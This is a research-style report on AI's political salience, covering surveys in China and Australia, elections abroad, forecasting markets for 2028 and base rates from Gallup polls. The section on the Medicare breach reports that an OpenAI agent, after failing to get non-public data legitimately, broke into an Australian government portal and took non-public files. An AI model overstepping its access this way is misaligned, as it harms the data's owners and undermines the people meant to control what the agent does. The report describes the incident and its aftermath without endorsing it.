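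None of this shows that catastrophic AI risk is prominent abroad. When YouGov asked people in several Western countries to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction, 9% to 16% chose robots or AI, while 53% to 65% chose nuclear war.

### What surveys can show about China

In the Ipsos survey results that Stanford HAI compiled, people in China and Indonesia were the most excited about AI, and fewer than half in either country were nervous about it. In China, 78% expected AI to save them time, compared with 56% across all the countries surveyed.

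The enthusiasm may well be genuine. Chinese people have seen their country's AI companies become world leaders, and *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reported that much of the world now considers China the leading AI power. But the Chinese government controls the press and censors social media, so people may hear a lot about new products and little about accidents or lost jobs. Some may also hesitate to criticize a technology their government promotes. Ipsos supplied the 2025 Chinese figures to Stanford HAI separately and may not have published them in its own reports, which makes them harder to check.

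Media control in China makes public attention to AI even harder to measure than public opinion. In a democracy, the number of news stories about AI roughly reflects how much interest editors expect from their readers. In China, it also depends on what officials want covered. A burst of articles about AI safety might mean the public was alarmed or the government was preparing new rules. A year with little coverage would be just as ambiguous. China's leaders could keep AI safety in the news through 2029 without any public pressure, and they could probably prevent a serious accident from causing a national debate.

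### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

Early on June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from one government health agency, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the response from emails and text messages presented to parliament. OpenAI had identified the breach by August 12 but did not email the responsible agency until September 10. The email went unnoticed in a public inbox for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

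The political response was strong for an incident that harmed no patients. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident unacceptable, raised it with OpenAI's chief executive, and used it in a speech at the United Nations to argue for AI standards. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament in October that they would welcome a law requiring them to report such intrusions, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. On November 10, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review and promised a new regulator. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that developers of the most advanced models would have to allow independent testing and report incidents quickly, though the government had not yet decided the penalties or which companies the law would cover.

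Mondaq's *Australia Now Has A National AI Plan. Now What?* describes how the same government had abandoned its plan for mandatory rules on high-risk AI less than a year earlier. The breach explains only part of the reversal. The government had created an Office of AI in July to oversee national standards, and TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that ministers were already talking about tighter regulation before they knew of the breach. The breach probably made the planned law stricter and harder to drop.

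We don't know whether the disclosure changed public opinion, because no pollster seems to have published Australians' answers to the same question from shortly before and after it. Concern had already been growing. In the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), 64% thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, up from 52% in 2024. In Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), 25% saw a risk of human extinction from AI within twenty years, up from 20% in 2023.

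A poll by Resolve, apparently from October 2026, found that 81% of Australians wanted AI regulation and 31% wanted development to slow down, according to VOV's *Người dân Australia gia tăng lo ngại về AI*. Concern was already so high that these figures can't be attributed to the breach. Only 33% opposed building data centers in Australia, about half the share of Americans who opposed having one in their community. The Australian question asked about the whole country, and people usually object less to data centers somewhere in their country than to one nearby. Even so, Australia does not seem to have had a backlash against data centers comparable to the American one.

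Other issues also competed strongly with AI for voters' attention. In an early November poll, the far-right One Nation party led Albanese's Labor party by 28% to 27%. The Straits Times' *Australian far-right party regains poll lead as government slips* (2026) linked the government's decline to inflation and rising interest rates. That is a news agency's interpretation rather than voters' own answers, but nothing in it suggests that AI was affecting party support in the weeks after the disclosure.

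### Elections abroad

Several large democracies will hold national elections by the end of 2029. The opinion data in the table come from Public First, except for Australia's, which come from the Lowy Institute.

| Country | Next national election | Public opinion of AI |
|---|---|---|
| France | April 2027, for president | Among the most negative |
| Australia | Due in 2028 | 64% see more risk than benefit |
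| Germany | Due by early 2029 | Negative, but less so than in France |
| India | Due by mid-2029 | Among the most positive |
| United Kingdom | Due by August 2029 | Negative, but less so than in France |
| Canada | Due by October 2029 | About as negative as in the United States |

Negative opinion alone won't make AI an election issue. No major party in these countries appears to have made AI risk a leading campaign theme by late 2026, though some small parties have backed specific policies. Before Australia's 2025 election, a campaign group asked parties whether they supported an AI safety institute and a binding AI law. Australians for AI Safety's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) listed the Greens and three smaller parties as fully supporting both. This is thin evidence that any of them had adopted AI as its own issue, because agreeing with a campaign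 group's proposals takes much less commitment than spending money to advertise them.

Small parties could matter more abroad than in the United States. Germany and the Australian Senate use proportional voting, which lets a party win seats with a modest share of the vote. Green parties used such systems to keep environmental issues in parliament when the larger parties weren't interested. A party could do the same for AI with the support of perhaps one voter in ten.

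*UK Compass* claims that views on AI are increasingly shaping how people in Britain vote, based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 adults, with extra interviews in closely contested constituencies. The British public may well want more regulation, as the survey found, but people asked about AI at length are likely to overstate its effect on their vote. American voters did much the same in 2026, calling AI a major factor but rarely choosing it as their top issue.

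Australia is the best early test, because the government plans to introduce its AI law in 2027, shortly before an election. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that the conservative opposition has welcomed the new safeguards, so the two sides may have little to argue about. That could change if the Trump administration, which has already objected to Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16, also attacked the AI law. Australian politicians would then have to choose between defending the law and softening it. That might keep AI in the news for months, although much of the coverage would probably be about Trump.

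## What do forecasters expect by 2028?

Most people who have made numerical forecasts about AI's role in American politics expect it to matter far more in 2028 than it did in 2026. Their estimates range from about 12% to 92%, but the forecasters are answering very different questions.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, combines its users' predictions into one estimate. Its *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology…* (2025) concerns the share of Americans who will name AI or technology as the country's top problem in January 2028. On Manifold, people bet play money on whether something will happen, and the market price serves as an estimate of its probability. Manifold's *Will AI be among the top 5 most important issues for voters* covers the months before the 2028 election, and its *In 2028, will AI be at least as big a political issue* compares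 AI with abortion. Ren and Khoja gave their own odds on both Manifold questions in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (2025).

| Forecast | Date | Estimate | Forecasters | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share naming AI or technology as the top problem in January 2028 (Metaculus) | August 2025 | 19.3% | 136 | Gallup's open question |
| | July 2026 | 11.7% | 96 | |
| Chance that AI is a top-five issue before the 2028 election (Manifold) | September 2024 | 51% | 27 | Gallup's ratings of issues |
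| | December 2025 | 58% | 51 | |
| | Spring 2026 | 64% to 73% | 52 to 56 | |
| Chance that AI is a top-five issue before the 2028 election (Ren and Khoja) | December 2025 | 45% | 2 | No poll named |
| Chance that AI is at least as big an issue as abortion in 2028 (Manifold) | March 2026 | 83% | About 2,600 | The judgment of the blogger Scott Alexander |
| | June 2026 | 92% | 2,680 | |
| Chance that AI is at least as big an issue as abortion by the end of 2028 (Ren and Khoja) | December 2025 | 85% | 2 | No measure named |

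### Why 12% and 70% can both be reasonable

A reading of 11.7% would be a very large change. In September 2026, it would have put AI third on Gallup's list, behind the government and the cost of living but ahead of immigration and the economy in general.

Metaculus usually reports the median of its users' combined predictions, so as a group they thought the result was about as likely to be above 11.7% as below it. If some users expect technology to stay at 1% and others expect an upheaval that takes it to 30%, the median may be a number that hardly anyone considers likely. That could have happened here, because the main reasons Metaculus displayed with the July estimate all supported a lower number. One was that people care about the economy, immigration and government, and another was that technology had stayed below 0.5% despite three years of AI news.

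The estimate fell by almost 8 points between August 2025 and July 2026. Gallup's figures barely moved in that time, which is a good reason to lower a forecast. But Metaculus also counted 40 fewer forecasters by July, and if the people who dropped out had expected an upheaval, the estimate would have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

The earlier figure of 19.3% is close to one in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem in October 2027, after a newspaper reveals that the leading company's AI is out of control. The scenario gives no odds for that poll result. Some Metaculus users had probably read *AI 2027*, though the match could be a coincidence.

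Manifold's top-five question is an easier test because it ranks issues by the share of voters who rate them extremely or very important. AI could make the top five and still fall far short of the Metaculus estimate. Health care was in roughly this position in autumn 2026, when half of voters rated it extremely important but only 3% of adults named it.

The two forecasts are also consistent. If 12% of Americans named AI unprompted, it would almost certainly be among the five highest-rated issues too. Anyone who sees a 50% chance of AI reaching that 12% should therefore put the chance of a top-five rating at 50% or more, and Manifold's traders did.

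AI ranked eleventh of sixteen issues in Pew's 2026 ratings, so to reach the top five on a list like Pew's, it would have to overtake six others in two years. Gallup would also have to include AI in the list it reads to voters, or AI would have no rating to rank. The market's wording counts job losses caused by AI, so people could dispute the result if voters rated "jobs" highly and AI much lower.

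Very few people set the Manifold price. It rose from 64% to 73% as the number of traders grew from 52 to 56. Total trading came to about 5,000 units of play money, roughly the combined starting balance of five new users. One trader in the abortion market placed a single bet of 10,000, about twice that total.

Ren and Khoja gave AI a 45% chance of reaching the top five, even though they expect extremely fast progress. They put a 65% chance on AI systems by the end of 2027 that can join a company like a remote employee and work alone for weeks. They may have been allowing for how far AI had to climb, since they ranked it around thirtieth at the time.

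Some commentators are much more confident but give no odds. McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash*, predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election, while acknowledging that it played no part in 2024. Noema's *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI* (2026) makes a similar claim. Neither specifies a result that would prove it wrong, and candidates could campaign on AI without many voters ranking it as their top issue.

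### As big as abortion

In *Grading my 2018 predictions for 2023* (2023), Scott Alexander gave a 20% chance that AI would be a bigger political issue than abortion by 2028, a 20% chance that it would be equal and a 60% chance that it would be smaller. His forecast led to a Manifold market on the question. By 2026, its traders were far more confident that AI would be the bigger issue, and Accrue's *Manifold Creator* listed the probability at 92% that June.

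This is the most traded of these markets, but the result depends on Alexander's judgment. He plans to weigh how much candidates talk about each issue, how much money goes to interest groups, and how much of the political conversation each issue takes up. In Manifold's comments, a trader quoted him as conceding, after seeing a survey, that AI was the bigger issue. Traders in 2026 were therefore partly predicting whether he would still think so two years later.

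Another trader objected that if people had to name the biggest political issue without a list, about 1% would say AI and perhaps 10% would say abortion. The guess for AI was about right, but the guess for abortion was far too high, since abortion never rose above 1% in Gallup's polls between March and September 2026. After rounding, technology matched or beat abortion in three of those seven months. A separate Manifold market on whether AI will rank at least as high as abortion in Gallup's poll in 2028 traded between 60% and 75% in the spring of 2026. If abortion stays at its 2026 level, 1% of responses could be enough for AI to match it.

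So AI can become "as big as abortion" partly because abortion has become a smaller issue. It can also fall behind abortion for reasons unrelated to AI. In 2018, Alexander put a 1% chance on the Supreme Court substantially overturning *Roe v. Wade* within five years, a forecast he later called his biggest failure. The court overturned *Roe* in 2022, and abortion became a leading issue in that year's midterms. Another ruling or a national ban could make it a leading issue again in 2028.

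One trader guessed that groups had spent between $250 million and $500 million on abortion in the 2024 elections, and that AI groups would spend around $200 million in 2026. The AI figure looks too high. The two main AI networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries and much less in the general election, though other groups and lobbying would add to that. Another trader pointed out that abortion has many single-issue voters and AI has hardly any. This objection is stronger if the question is about votes than if it is about conversation, and Alexander's rule counts both.

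Forecasting questions that one person resolves can leave it unclear what happened. Manifold's *8. AI a central issue in the 2026 U.S. midterms*, which had 20 traders, gave a 63% chance in March 2026. It resolves according to how the *Forbes* contributor Rob Toews judges his own prediction. He could defend a yes by citing the 56% of voters who called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, or a no by citing the 1% in Cygnal's poll.

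### How forecasters did in 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran a survey on what would happen in 2025. It asked forecasters what share of Americans would name technology as the top problem in response to Gallup's question. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025), 421 people took part between November 30, 2024, and January 20, 2025. According to Manifold's *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement as the US's most…*, AI Digest would average Gallup's last four monthly readings of the year and take into account a separate AI category if Gallup created one.

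The readings hardly changed. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the survey, gave Gallup's December 2025 figure as 1%. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, reported that the survey's combined forecast had been about right on technical benchmarks and too low on the companies' revenue, but too high on public salience.

A version of the same question on Metaculus, *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement as the US's most…*, did better. Its estimate was 1.15%, almost exactly the December reading, though it may have rested on very few people. In February 2025, the question had only four forecasters, whose median was 1.35%. Ten people from a Harvard student group on AI safety arrived at 1.24% that month. All of these forecasts were close to predicting no change, which is usually sensible for a number this small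 over one year. They are little evidence of whether the same people could foresee a jump.

The overestimate in the larger survey may reflect who took part. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the respondents as mostly junior people who expected advanced AI fairly soon and saw a high risk of catastrophe. People who think about AI a lot can overestimate how often everyone else does. Metaculus and Manifold users probably share this bias to some degree, which is a reason to lower their forecasts for 2028.

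Cotra expected the combined revenue of leading AI companies to roughly triple during 2025. On the survey's figures, it grew nearly sevenfold. She suspects the starting figure was too low, which would make her error smaller, but the industry still grew faster than she expected. She also somewhat overestimated how many people would name AI in Gallup's poll. Faster AI growth evidently doesn't have to make more people put AI first, at least within a year.

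Cotra's median forecast for December 2026 was 2%, with a 20% chance of a figure above 7%. September's reading of 1% was at the bottom of her central range. Even if December matches her median, the share would have to grow almost sixfold in thirteen months to reach the Metaculus estimate. Cotra called Gallup's measure awkward and said she would rather track AI's median rank among issues, but she knew of no regular poll that measured it.

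Experts outside these forecasting communities would be a useful check. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel regularly surveys more than 300 experts and 60 "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records. Its first three rounds covered subjects such as work, science, companionship and electricity use, but the main published results included no forecasts of public attention.

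### How often does an issue go from 1% to 10%?

Another check on the Metaculus estimate is how often a tiny category in Gallup's polls has become a large one. The table gives four well-known cases, with approximate historical figures.

| Issue | Before the rise | Peak | Time at 10% or more | March to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | About 2% in early 1985 | 38% in November 1989 | About four years | 1% or less |
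| Terrorism | Under 0.5% before September 11, 2001 | 46% in October 2001 | Much of the next three years | 1% or less |
| Race relations | About 1% in November 2014 | 19% in June 2020, after first jumping to 13% in December 2014 | Briefly, then again in 2016 and 2020 | 2% to 5% |
| COVID-19 | Did not exist | 45% in April 2020 | Most of two years | Under 0.5% |

Concern about drugs rose most slowly, taking about two years to reach 10%. Crack cocaine was spreading, newspapers covered it heavily, and President George H. W. Bush devoted a televised address to drugs in September 1989. Concern about the other three issues jumped within weeks, after terrorist attacks, after protests over police killings of Black men, and at the start of a pandemic. In each case people could see deaths or a threat to their own families. None of the four rises began with a new product or an expert warning about the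 future.

When many more people start naming one problem, fewer usually name others. The share naming economic problems fell from 39% in early September 2001 to 20% a month later, but was back at 33% by January. Gallup recorded a similar fall in December 2015, from 39% to 21%, after terrorist attacks in Paris and San Bernardino, and the share had fully recovered by February. A frightening event can therefore lead fewer people to name even the economy, though sometimes only for a couple of months.

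Gallup's September 2026 table had 30 categories at 1% or less. If there were about 30 in each of the 20 two-year periods between 1985 and 2025, small issues had about 600 chances to jump. Four jumps would give a rough base rate of 0.7%. The table certainly misses some jumps, but even twelve would make the rate only 2%.

AI is a much better candidate for a jump than most of those categories, such as welfare and care for the elderly. It gets far more news coverage, and new models and incidents keep arriving. On Accrue's list, Manifold traders also give a 42% chance that AI will cause a visible break in American growth, productivity or unemployment by 2028. A jump in unemployment could push AI up Gallup's list, although higher productivity alone probably would not. If these advantages make AI ten times as likely to jump as an ordinary small issue, its chance of reaching 10% within two years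 would be between 7% and 20%. That is far below the 50% chance of passing 11.7% that the Metaculus estimate implies.

This calculation is crude because Gallup has added and removed categories over the decades and the multiplier of ten is a guess. The four remembered cases are also a biased sample, since people remember the issues that jumped. Someone who expects AI to put millions out of work by 2027 can reasonably say that no earlier small issue resembles it. But their forecast then depends almost entirely on whether the job losses happen in time, and earlier estimates suggest that even 2 more points of unemployment would probably leave AI below 10%.

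The Metaculus question is harder still because it covers a single month. After an AI disaster in the spring of 2027, AI could pass 10% that summer and fall to 3% by January 2028.
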